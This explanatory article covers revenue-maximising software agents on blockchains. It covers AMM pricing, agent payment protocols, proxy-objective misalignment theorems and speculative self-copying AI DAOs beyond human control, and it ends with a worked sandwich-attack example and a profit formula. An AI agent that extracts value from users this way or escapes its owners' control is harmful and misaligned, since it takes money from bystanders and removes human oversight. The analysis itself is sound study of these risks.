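# Revenue-maximising software agents in blockchain markets and the harm they can cause

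## What is an autonomous economic agent, and how does it trade on a blockchain?

An autonomous economic agent is a computer program that acts with little or no supervision to produce economic value for its owner. These programs trade cryptocurrency, lend it out, sell services and pay other programs for data. Many operate on blockchains, which are public ledgers that a network of computers keeps in agreement. Blockchains suit them because anyone with the right cryptographic key can move money without a bank account, and a program can hold a key as easily as a person can. Traders have run simple bots on these markets for years, and more recently developers have given wallets to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Most of these programs are built only to increase their balance, and the worry is that some ways of doing so take money from other people or damage a market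 that others rely on.

### The definition

The term "autonomous economic agent" comes from Fetch.ai, a company that built an open-source toolkit for writing such programs. Autonolas, the project behind a later offshoot of the toolkit, defines the agent as "an intelligent agent acting on an owner's behalf, with limited or no interference", whose goal is to generate economic value for the owner. Fetch.ai's definition uses nearly the same words.

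An agent's owner can be a person, an organisation or another application. An application that owns an agent has its own owner, so there can be several layers of software between a trade and a human being. The agent serves only its owner. In Fetch.ai's scheme, it is self-interested and is not required to consider the interests of other agents or of the system in which they all trade.

"Limited or no interference" covers a wide range of agents. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) surveyed 317 works and sorted the links between agents and blockchains into five patterns: agents that only read the ledger, agents that simulate and propose transactions, agents that execute transactions under delegated authority, agents that sign by themselves, and agents that work in groups. People use the word "agent" for all of these, though a program that can only read the ledger cannot lose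 anyone's money unless a person or another program acts on its output.

An autonomous economic agent can pursue forms of economic value other than profit. Autonolas's examples are acquiring goods from a list, managing exposure to a market, and cutting an application's transaction costs to benefit its users. But the owner of a trading agent has to give it a goal that a program can compute, and the obvious choice is a wallet's balance. The agent must also act on its own initiative. A program that runs only when called is a tool, and Fetch.ai's scheme excludes it.

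### Fixed rules, learning and language models

The definition does not require a minimum level of intelligence. Fixed-rule bots, learning algorithms and language-model agents all meet it, but some are much harder for their owners to predict than others.

A fixed-rule bot does what its programmer wrote. Minarsch, Hosseini and colleagues, in *Trading Agent Competition with Autonomous Economic Agents*, built a small economy at Fetch.ai in which such bots trade beside learning ones. Each agent starts with some goods and some money, and tries to maximise the score

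u = m + Σ sᵢ ln(xᵢ)

where m is its money, xᵢ is the number of units of good i that it holds (one or more), and sᵢ is the weight of that good. The weights add up to 1, and the logarithm makes each further unit worth less than the one before. The fixed-rule agent computes how far its score would fall if it gave up a unit, and asks at least that price. It also computes how far its score would rise with one more unit, and bids no more than that. With a weight of 0.5 and two units in hand, it would ask at least 0.35 for one of them (0.5 × ln 2) and bid at most 0.20 for a third (0.5 × ln 1.5). Anyone who knows the holdings and the weights can work out its prices in advance.

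The learning agents in the competition are scored the same way but set prices differently. For each good, they divide the range from 0 to 20 into steps of 0.2 and estimate the chance that a counterparty will accept each price. An acceptance raises the estimate, a refusal lowers it, and the agent offers the price with the highest estimate. Its prices therefore come from its history of successes and failures, not from its programmer, and depend on who else was trading at the time.

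A language-model agent starts with a goal stated in ordinary words. The model breaks the goal into steps, calls tools such as a price feed or a wallet, reads the results and plans again. Algithami points to a mismatch between language models and blockchains. A language model can produce different output from the same input, invent facts, and follow instructions that a stranger has planted in the text it reads, whereas a blockchain executes a valid transaction exactly as written. A language-model agent can also write and start a fixed-rule bot.

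### What a blockchain market consists of

A wallet is the set of keys that lets a person or program spend the tokens at a blockchain address. Tokens are tradable units on the ledger. Ether, or ETH, is the native token of Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to keep its value equal to that of an ordinary currency, as the firm Circle does with USDC and the US dollar. To spend tokens, the holder uses a key to sign a message called a transaction. Algithami compares this signing power to a bearer asset because whoever has the key controls the money, whether that is the owner, a thief or a program.

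A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that holds assets and runs as written when a transaction calls it. Exchanges and lending services on Ethereum are smart contracts.

On Ethereum, a new transaction usually goes into a public queue, where anyone can read it before it takes effect. About every twelve seconds, a validator, one of the many computers that maintain the ledger, adds a block of transactions from the queue. The validator can choose which transactions to include and their order, but most validators sell that choice to specialist firms called block builders. On newer networks that run on top of Ethereum, such as Coinbase's Base, a single operator commonly orders the transactions. The sender of each transaction pays a network fee ("gas"), and a higher fee tends to get the transaction an earlier place.

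Smart contracts cannot look up facts outside the chain, so they depend on services called oracles to report them, most often prices. Lending contracts use these prices to value collateral, which must be worth more than the loan because the contract does not identify the borrower. Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ETH at $2,000 each and borrows $12,000 in stablecoins, and the contract allows debt of up to 80 per cent of the collateral's value. If the oracle reports an ETH price below $1,500, the collateral is worth less than $15,000 and the debt exceeds the limit. The contract then permits liquidation, in which anyone may repay debt on the borrower's behalf and take collateral in return, at a discount. Bots watch for such loans and compete to liquidate them first.

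### A price from a formula

Stock exchanges match buyers with sellers. An automated market maker needs no matching. It is a smart contract that holds reserves of two tokens and trades one for the other at a price that follows from the reserves. In the best-known design the product of the two reserves stays constant:

x · y = k

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (x) and 2,000,000 dollar tokens (y). Then k is 2,000,000,000, and the price of a very small purchase is y/x, or $2,000 per ETH. If a buyer pays in 100,000 dollar tokens, the dollar reserve rises to 2,100,000, so the ETH reserve has to fall to 2,000,000,000 / 2,100,000 = 952.38. Without fees, the buyer receives the difference, 47.62 ETH.

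At $2,000 each, the same money would have bought 50 ETH. The buyer paid $2,100 per ETH on average because the purchase itself pushed the price up, and the price is now 2,100,000 / 952.38 = $2,205. A second buyer who pays in 100,000 at this price gets only 43.29 ETH. Two people who send identical orders at the same moment can end up 4.33 ETH apart, roughly $9,000, and whoever orders the transactions in the block decides which of them comes first. Traders limit this loss by stating in the transaction the smallest amount they will accept. If the pool would pay out less, the contract cancels the trade.

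### One trade, from goal to settlement

Suppose a firm gives a language-model agent a wallet holding 150,000 dollar-pegged tokens and tells it to spend 100,000 of them on ETH today, at no more than $2,150 per ETH.

1. The agent reads the wallet's balance and the reserves of several pools. It may pay another program for market data.
2. It selects the pool from the example above and drafts a transaction: pay in 100,000 dollar tokens, accept no fewer than 47 ETH. It also drafts an approval that lets the pool's contract collect the tokens from the wallet.
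3. Other software simulates the draft against the current state of the ledger and compares it with limits that the firm has set, such as a daily budget or a list of permitted contracts.
4. The wallet software signs the transaction.
5. The transaction waits in the public queue until a block builder places it in a block.
6. The contract runs. If earlier trades in the block have pushed the price too high, the trade fails and the firm loses only the network fee. Otherwise dollar tokens and ETH change hands in a single step, so neither side can take payment and withhold the goods.

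Minarsch and colleagues note that some blockchains can still undo a confirmed transaction until it reaches a point called finality. An agent has to allow for this further wait when it plans its next trade.

A person can veto this trade at any time before step 4. The firm chooses the goal, the sum in the wallet, the price limit and the permitted contracts, and it can require an employee to approve each signature. Between signing and inclusion in a block, the firm can only try to replace the trade by sending a competing transaction from the same wallet with a higher fee. After settlement, nobody at the firm can reverse the trade. If the agent signs by itself, the firm therefore controls the trade almost entirely through limits it set beforehand.

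Developers often leave such limits out. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 377 problem reports from public software projects that connect agents to blockchains. The largest group, 118 reports, concerned missing security controls. In one case, an agent's tool could run arbitrary commands on the host computer without any check. The missing controls may have led to few losses, and public projects may be more or less secure than trading firms' private code.

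Payment companies are testing agents that spend within a budget. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a marketing agency told an agent to prepare a campaign for a protein bar. The agency approved the budget, and the agent made nine payments within it to two suppliers, one of social media research and one of images.

Agents can also bargain with each other directly. In the Fetch.ai competition, one agent calls for proposals, the other names goods and a price, and the first accepts or declines. If it accepts, the proposer must confirm with a matching acceptance, because another deal may have changed its position in the meantime. The trade settles only if both agents sign it.

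### Paying by web request: x402

Card fees make it impractical for an agent to buy a single data query for a fraction of a cent by card. Jin and colleagues cite a standard online charge of 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents. Coinbase introduced the x402 payment protocol in May 2025 to make such small payments practical, and has since handed it to the Linux Foundation. The name refers to "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's designers reserved long ago but websites hardly used.

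Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, describes how a program pays for a resource. The program requests the resource from a server, which returns the code 402 and a price. The program then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary, called the facilitator, verifies the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. Hodge found that 99.6 per cent of the value moved in USDC. No person reviews the payment between signature and submission, so there is no point at which a bank's usual confirmation step or hold could apply.

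Estimates of x402 use differ enormously, mainly because they are based on different definitions. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted payments on Base that went through known facilitators, and Jin and colleagues did much the same for a later month. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment with the type of signature x402 uses, whatever the payment's purpose.

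| Source | What it counts | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Jin and colleagues | x402 on Base | 30 days to 3 August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,049 |
| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Bitquery | All payments with this type of signature, on five blockchains | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

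We can learn little about agents from the $2.59 billion, because Bitquery reports that 88 per cent of it passed through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Payment counts are no better as a guide to demand. On Base, Bitquery found one wallet that had sent 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, about three every second.

Ling and colleagues looked hardest at whether the payments were real commerce. The usual signs of fake trading don't work here, because honest agents' payments are also automated, frequent and repetitive. So they traced whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own cluster of linked wallets. In 21 per cent of payments it provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. A further 64 per cent stayed between linked wallets. Some of these may be honest bookkeeping by a company that manages wallets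 for customers, but they are not evidence of independent buyers. Of the $44.1 million paid, at most $20.3 million could have been real commerce, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that they could name. Inflating the number of payments costs almost nothing because facilitators pay the network fees, which Ling and colleagues put at about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments.

Hodge estimated how much of the commerce came from agents. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He attributed 0.6 per cent of this to agents under a strict test and 7.5 per cent under a lenient one, or between $150,000 and $1.9 million in about sixteen months. Both tests assume that an agent pays varying prices, so they miss any agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price. No test of this kind can be exact,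 because a language model and a ten-line script leave identical records on the ledger.

Use may be falling. BTC-ECHO's *Stablecoins statt Netflix-Abo?* reported about 236 million payments worth $56.5 million since launch, but only about three million in the latest 30 days. None of these counts measures trading by bots on exchanges, which is a separate and much older business.

### Proof of permission and identity: AP2 and ERC-8004

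The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses whether the owner authorised the purchase, a question x402 leaves open. Under the AP2 specification, a Checkout Mandate secures what the agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment. Both can serve as evidence in a dispute. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, explains that a mandate closes when the checkout is final and from then on records authorisation for one specific amount.

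Google developed AP2 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026 (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The version Google released at the same time supports payments with no human present. The user gives instructions in advance, and the agent can then buy, for example, scarce concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that the signed record can show what information each party had, but doesn't help when the agent buys something the user never approved. Evidence on adoption is limited. *AP2*, a page by the software vendor Lumar last checked in July 2026, describes early pilots and a flat trend.

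*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for finding agents and judging whether to trust them. It proposes three public registries on the blockchain. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores scores from clients, and the validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. An agent's identity is a token. Under the text that Ethereum publishes, whoever owns the token owns the agent and may transfer it, so a buyer can acquire an agent together with the ratings it earned under a previous owner.

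Registrations have grown quickly. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities on 3 August 2026, about six months after the standard went live on Ethereum, and 62 per cent of them were on BNB Smart Chain. Far fewer seem to lead to a working agent. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all registrations on three networks up to 13 May 2026. They found a valid description file with at least one live service for 3 per cent of identities on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base. A live service is weak evidence of autonomy, and many advertised agents do not trade by themselves. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offer tools to other programs. Of these, 445 had sent a transaction in the first seven months of 2026, and about 15 per cent of their transactions were trades on an exchange.

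The reputation scores are even weaker. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. They flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base as coordinated fakes, in which many wallets pose as independent clients. Without the flagged reviews, 87 per cent of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback. The validation registry, which might have been a better basis for trust, was not yet running on any of the three networks.

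## Why would maximising revenue harm anyone, if markets reward what people want?

A seller earns money only if someone chooses to pay, and people rarely pay more for something than they think it is worth. An agent that makes money by trading is therefore usually giving other people something they want. Economists have a precise version of this argument, but it depends on conditions that often fail. When those conditions fail, an agent can make money by leaving other people worse off.

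### When profit tracks benefit

Suppose an agent sells market reports that cost it $2 each to produce. One buyer values a report at $5, another at $4 and a third at $3. At a price of $2.50, all three buy. The agent makes $1.50 and the buyers gain $4.50, so together they are $6 better off. A rival that could produce the reports for $1 each could charge less and still earn more, while using fewer resources. Neither seller is trying to benefit the buyers, but each can profit only by supplying something worth more to them than it costs to make.

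The general result is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. It shows that a market in equilibrium is Pareto optimal under certain conditions, which means that no further exchange could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Buyers and sellers must compete, so that nobody can set the price alone. Everyone must know what they are buying. No trade may have an externality, which is a cost or benefit to someone outside the trade. The theorem also assumes that people own what they trade and that someone enforces this ownership, since otherwise an agent could take what it wanted.

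Strictly speaking, the argument that markets reward what people want defends maximising profit rather than revenue. An agent told to maximise revenue alone would spend $10 to take in $9. A wallet's balance is closer to profit because the agent pays its costs from the wallet.

A market can be Pareto-optimal and still very unequal. Revenue-maximising agents respond to what people want in proportion to what those people can pay, so a person with no money has no influence on what the agents produce.

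### What changes when a condition fails

If the agent in the example were the only seller, it could make a total profit of $3 by charging $5 and selling to one buyer, $4 by charging $4 and selling to two, or $3 by charging $3 and selling to three. It would charge $4 because that price is the most profitable. The third buyer would go without a report that was worth $1 more to them than it cost to make. The total gain would fall from $6 to $5, while the agent's profit would rise from $1.50 to $4.

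Even with competition restored, buyers lose money if the reports are worthless and they believe fake reviews. At $2.50 each, the agent still makes $1.50 and the buyers lose $7.50. Xiong and colleagues found that fake reviews can be very cheap on the agent registries.

Suppose the reports are good, but each sale imposes an externality of $3 on outsiders. Three sales then turn the total gain of $6 into a loss of $3. The agent's profit is the same as before, so it has no financial reason to stop. If ownership is insecure, the agent can take $2.50 from someone's wallet without spending $2 to produce a report.

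Fixing one market failure can make things worse while another remains, a result that economists call the theory of the second best, so a more competitive market is not necessarily safer. If each report causes $3 of damage, a monopolist that sells two reports causes a net loss of $1. Competition lowers the price, so a third report is sold and the net loss grows to $3.

The philosopher Joseph Heath built a theory of business ethics on these conditions. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, he argues that firms may seek profit because doing so in a well-functioning market benefits society, so a firm that profits from a market failure undermines its own justification. Rauterberg (2016) adds in *The Corporation's Place in Society* that when markets fail, managers can make shareholders richer without making the economy more efficient. Endörfer and Larue (2022) object in *What's the Point of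 Efficiency?* that Heath's rule against profiting from market failures permits significant harms even under perfect competition. Still, a human manager can follow that rule, while an agent whose only goal is to increase its balance has no reason to treat money made from a market failure differently from any other money.

### Goodhart's law and the missing parts of a goal

The balance is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the owner gives the agent in place of what people want. Such measures often stop tracking the goal once someone optimises for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

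*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists four ways a single agent can go wrong by optimising a measure, and all four have counterparts in trading. The first is noise. A firm that tests a thousand trading rules and keeps the most profitable has probably kept a lucky one. The second is an omitted factor that matters only at the extreme. A rule tested with small orders can ignore their effect on the price, but with large orders that effect may decide whether the rule makes money. Third, optimisation can push the system into a new regime, as when an agent builds up a position so large that it cannot sell without crashing the price. Finally, the agent may mistake correlation for causation. If good sellers have many good reviews, an agent might buy reviews, and reviews would then stop being evidence of quality.

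Writing down everything that matters is hard. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract. Both have to put an intention into terms that another party will act on, and part of the intention gets lost. Contracts between people are usually incomplete. Economists once modelled contracts that covered everything the client cared about, but *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) notes that such contracts turn out complex and strange.

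An agent that maximises revenue can fail its owner, for example by earning money in a way that gets the owner sued. It can also do exactly what its owner wants and still harm others, because the owner does not mind where the money comes from. In that case, aligning the agent's incentives more closely with the owner's would not help the victims.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Suppose an agent can divide 100 units of effort between two goods, a and b, and only a is included in its reward. In a market, b might be the accuracy of public information or the safety of other people's deposits. People value both goods, and welfare is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either good adds less welfare than the one before.

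| Stage | a (the agent's score) | b | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 50 units idle | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| The agent has used the idle effort | 75 | 25 | 13.66 |
| It has shifted 15 units from b to a | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| It has shifted everything | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The score rises at every stage, while welfare rises and then returns to where it began. An owner who checked the results at (75, 25) would see that the agent had done a lot of good and might well decide to let it continue. Welfare then falls slowly at first. The first unit of effort shifted away from b lowers it by 0.04, and the last lowers it by 0.95. The best possible split, (50, 50), would give welfare of 14.14, but the agent never reaches it because it has no reason to raise b.

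Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are scarce, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives an agent a fixed proxy that counts only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and the agent keeps changing the world to increase the proxy until the proxy can rise no further.

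Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something the proxy includes. The proxy would go up, so the process could not have settled.

Hitting the floor need not be a disaster. In the effort example b cannot fall below zero, and welfare ends no lower than it began. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no such limit:

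1. For any level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
2. At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. This holds whichever attributes the designer picked and whichever algorithm the agent uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the compactness condition is necessary. Without it, an agent can maximise at least one proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

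The floor matters if the agent can damage b as well as neglect it. Suppose b can fall below zero, and each unit of damage frees one more unit of effort for a and subtracts one unit from welfare. At (121, −21) welfare is 11 − 21 = −10, and it keeps falling as the score rises. An agent that can drain other people's accounts therefore has a much lower floor than one that can only ignore them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system. Its designers can measure advertising revenue easily, engagement quality with some effort, and community well-being hardly at all. They reward the system for revenue and engagement quality, but not for well-being or diversity of content. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. Bitcoin similarly pays miners for computation regardless of the harm their electricity use does to others.

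It is fair to object that the theorem is not a forecast, because real agents are never this thorough. The agent in the model has no rivals or spending limits, its objective never changes, and the proof does not show how long the decline takes. Regular correction helps a great deal even in the model. At (75, 25), another unit of b is worth more than another unit of a, so an owner could reward b instead and stop the agent at (50, 50). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that corrections of this kind guarantee improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react. A trading agent that can act in every block may not meet the second condition.

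The theorem doesn't contradict the welfare theorem either. If the agent had to pay for any damage to b, then b would affect its balance and the proxy would no longer leave it out. The welfare theorem's condition that trades have no externalities has the same effect, because it means that every cost falls on someone who agreed to bear it.

### Why neither malice nor understanding is needed

The agent in the effort example has no information about b. It is a mindless optimiser. Such a system can be as simple as a ten-line script, and it raises a measured quantity while giving no weight to anything the measure leaves out.

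Manheim describes two simple pricing bots on Amazon that drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. This can happen if each bot sets its price at a fixed multiple of the other's and the product of the two multiples is greater than 1. Both prices then rise without limit. Neither program was designed to overcharge anyone, and neither took account of what the book was worth. The episode was comic because nobody had to buy the book, but a similar mistake could harm borrowers whose collateral depends on an automated price.

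More understanding would not necessarily make an agent safer. An agent that knows whom a trade will hurt still has no reason to avoid it if its only goal is to increase its balance. Language models are a less clear case because they learn some human norms in training. Experiments on competing models test how well they follow those norms when money is at stake.

### How competition can remove restraint

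Suppose two trading agents start with the same capital. One earns 3 per cent a month using strategies that hurt outsiders, and the other earns 2 per cent without them. If both reinvest everything, the harmful agent will control 64 per cent of their combined capital after five years and 76 per cent after ten, even if neither changes its behaviour. Investors comparing returns would speed this up by moving their money to the harmful agent, and programmers would copy it because it earns more.

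A bot that declines a harmful trade may not protect the victim, because another bot can make the same trade seconds later. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* raises the same difficulty for Heath, arguing that even if no manager exploited market failures, markets would not become efficient while everyone else kept exploiting those failures.

All this assumes that the harm is profitable. If customers can see the harm and avoid the agent responsible, or if fines cost it more than the extra 1 per cent a month, competition removes the harmful agent instead. If many rivals adopt the same harmful strategy, they may also compete away its profit. Manheim is generally pessimistic, at least about safety. He expects constant pressure to put performance first and thinks safe systems are unlikely to run as fast as unsafe ones.

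### Failures that take more than one agent

Manheim describes five kinds of multi-agent failure, which he defines as cases where an agent that could have done well damages its own results because of what other agents do. A designer can often find a single agent's error by running the agent alone, but that test can miss multi-agent failures because each agent may work well until it meets the others.

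| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents jointly push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate | Fleets in separate regions each catch local fish, and together they collapse the population |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists spend effort competing for grants that they could have spent on research |
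| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits the gaps in another's model of the world | Traders make real trades that lure others into buying, then profit from the price change |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent gives another false or selected evidence | Traders post orders that they intend to cancel |
| Goal co-option | One agent takes control of a system that another depends on | An attacker alters the victim's reward or its output |

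Accidental steering does not require a hostile agent. In one of Manheim's models, each agent chooses a number, and the sum of the numbers is added to every agent's result until it passes a threshold T. Above T, the sum is subtracted instead. If ten agents each choose 10 and T is 100, each gets 100, leaving out a constant. If one of them raises its number to 11, each gets −101. The agents cannot see each other's numbers, so none of them knows how close the sum is to T.

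The definition covers only damage to an agent's own goal, so it leaves out harm to bystanders. It is also little help in judging how often these failures happen. Manheim supports his list mostly with simplified models and examples from human institutions. In 2018 he thought the failures seen by then had caused minimal disruption, but he expected them to get worse as agents became more sophisticated.

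### Two arguments from 2016

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a set of smart contracts that holds funds and follows coded rules, usually with votes by people who own its tokens. In *AI DAOs* (2016), Trent McConaghy, an AI researcher who had moved into blockchain work, proposed putting AI in charge of one. His ArtDAO generates an image, records its claim to the work on a blockchain, sells a number of editions on a marketplace for cryptocurrency, and then makes more art. No person has to receive the proceeds, so the organisation can own itself and grow richer indefinitely. McConaghy saw that a government would have trouble taxing it, and that people might be unable to control it once it was running.

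He also imagined such organisations copying themselves. In Hampshire's retelling in *Bot Club Legal Bots*, an art DAO could copy its own code, add functions from public software libraries and launch the result as a new DAO. Some copies might not be traceable to any human author. Copies that earned more could pay for more copies, so selection would favour earning over art, whatever the first programmer intended.

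Selling pictures to willing buyers is mostly harmless. The risk is that an ArtDAO built to maximise revenue would have no reason to keep selling art if it found a more lucrative trade.

In the same year, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a whole economy of such firms in *Ascended Economy?*, a post on Slate Star Codex. In his example, a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, and each step is profitable. Later, an automated fund owns the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy is still growing at this point, even though it no longer serves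 anybody.

Alexander himself doubts much of this. He reasons that the first companies had to sell to people and later ones had to sell to those companies, so every chain should end in something a person wants. A robot maker and a steel producer could trade with each other forever, but nobody has a reason to pay for such a loop, and it could arise only by accident. He also thinks that human shareholders should be at the end of every chain of ownership, though he asks his readers whether that is right. He still worries that if a hundred layers separate a mine from a consumer, and each serves the next slightly badly, the total error could be large. With 99 per cent fidelity at each layer, only about 37 per cent would remain after a hundred.

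He does not expect this future, because he thinks a superintelligent system would probably emerge from a laboratory and transform the world before anyone could build an economy around it. He claims only that if AI advanced without such a jump, while the economy grew fast, something like the ascended economy would follow.

### Do owners, law and customers still constrain the firm?

The natural reply to both arguments is that ordinary companies seek profit too, and that owners, law and customers keep most of them tolerable.

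Owners have been harder to remove than McConaghy expected. *Decentralized Organizations* (2025) concludes that the autonomy and decentralisation of DAOs are still mainly aspirations. Anyone with tokens can vote in a typical DAO, but a few large holders often decide the result, as Fortune (2026) reports. Projects that resemble the ArtDAO also involve people. The Art Newspaper (2025) describes an AI artist called Keke, whose first collection included 99 digital works that sold for about $400,000 in total. The human artist Alejandro Cartagena guided the selection. An owner can therefore switch an agent off, but may not want to if the agent harms strangers and the owner receives the money.

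The law is harder to enforce against a program that nobody controls. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2018), the first famous DAO, called The DAO, raised about $160 million in 2016. Someone exploited a bug in its code to drain more than $50 million, and no central authority could recover the money. Alexander gives the example of a ride-hailing service that consists only of code and pays strangers to run it. The police could arrest its programmer, but to destroy the service they would have to arrest every driver and passenger.

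He may overstate the difficulty. McConaghy's own recipe allows the ArtDAO to rent computing power from Amazon and sell through companies such as Getty or Shopify, and a court can give orders to all of them. He also names decentralised substitutes for these services, so how much control courts have over the ArtDAO depends partly on how good the substitutes become. Regulation doesn't fully restrain ordinary companies either. As Alexander points out, they look for loopholes and sometimes capture their regulators.

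Customers are the strongest check on an ArtDAO, because it earns nothing unless people like its pictures, but they are a much weaker check on a trading bot. When a bot buys first and makes someone else's purchase more expensive, that person is not its customer, did not choose to deal with it, and cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere.

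## How do trading bots profit at the expense of other users of a blockchain exchange?

A bot can buy ahead of another user only if it knows what that user is about to do and gets its own transaction placed earlier in the block. Ethereum makes both possible because its main queue of pending transactions is public and whoever builds a block can put the transactions in any order.

### Maximal extractable value

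Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. A stock exchange has a single operator that can process orders first come, first served. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a review by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, explains that a decentralised network cannot do this because its computers cannot agree on timestamps that are both precise and hard to fake.

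Validators could collect this profit themselves, but most leave the search to specialists called searchers, whose bots scan the queue, work out a profitable sequence of transactions and pay to have it included in the next block. Several searchers often find the same opportunity and bid against each other. ESMA reports that searchers often pay the validator most of their revenue, sometimes 90 per cent or more.

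The three main strategies differ in who bears the cost.

| Strategy | What the bot does | Who pays | What other people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage | Buys a token where it is cheap and sells it where it is dear | The people who supplied the mispriced pool's tokens | Prices that agree across exchanges |
| Liquidation | Repays part of a risky loan and takes collateral at a discount | The borrower | Protection for lenders |
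| Sandwich attack | Buys just before a user's purchase and sells just after it | The user | Extra fees for validators and the pool |

The borrower from the first section owes $12,000 against 10 ETH. If ETH falls to $1,490, the debt exceeds 80 per cent of the collateral. With a 5 per cent discount, a bot might repay $6,000 and take ETH worth $6,300. The borrower is $300 worse off, but accepted these terms when taking the loan, which is now back within its limit, and the lenders are safer. Liquidations become more dangerous when many happen at once and push the price down further, as happens in some market collapses.

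### A sandwich attack, step by step

For example, a user might want to spend 100,000 dollar tokens on ETH in the pool from the first section, which holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 dollar tokens. Without fees or interference from other traders, the user would receive 47.62 ETH. A bot detects the order in the queue and places one trade before it and one after it.

| Step | ETH in the pool | Dollar tokens in the pool | Result |
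|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | The price is $2,000 per ETH |
| The bot pays in 100,000 | 952.38 | 2,100,000 | The bot receives 47.62 ETH |
| The user pays in 100,000 | 909.09 | 2,200,000 | The user receives 43.29 ETH |
| The bot sells its 47.62 ETH | 956.71 | 2,090,498 | The bot receives 109,502 dollar tokens |

The bot makes $9,502 and finishes with no ETH, so later price changes don't affect it. The user receives 4.33 ETH less than they would have without the bot. The bot can also send the three transactions as a bundle that executes in this order or not at all, which removes nearly all its risk.

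Real attacks are usually smaller. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes one from 10 May 2025 against a user who was spending 0.83 ETH on a token called RATO. A bot bought 319 million RATO for 1.587 ETH immediately before the user's trade and sold them for 1.642 ETH immediately after, making about $128 in revenue. The user received 157 million RATO instead of 167 million, a loss of almost 6 per cent.

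Bots also profit in other ways from having their transactions run before a user's. ESMA describes bots that copy a profitable transaction and submit it with a higher fee, so that the copy runs first. A bot that has supplied tokens to a pool can also withdraw them just before a user's trade and put them back afterwards. With fewer tokens in the pool, the trade moves the price further against the user.

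### How a price limit caps the profit

The smallest amount of ETH that the user will accept, M, also limits the bot. If the bot pushes the price so far that the user would receive less than M, the user's trade fails and the bot can't profit from it. The most profitable attack therefore leaves the user with exactly M.

The maximum profit follows from the reserves. After the attack, the user has M and the bot has no ETH, so the pool holds 1,000 − M. The product of the reserves stays at 2,000,000,000, so the pool must then hold 2,000,000,000 / (1,000 − M) dollar tokens. Without the bot it would hold 2,100,000, the original reserve plus the user's payment, and the bot has taken the difference:

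profit = 2,100,000 − 2,000,000,000 / (1,000 − M)

| Smallest amount the user accepts | Largest purchase the bot can make first | Bot's profit before fees |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5 ETH | $2,566 | $262 |
| 47 ETH | $13,448 | $1,364 |
| 45 ETH | $58,778 | $5,759 |
| 43.29 ETH | $100,000 | $9,502 |
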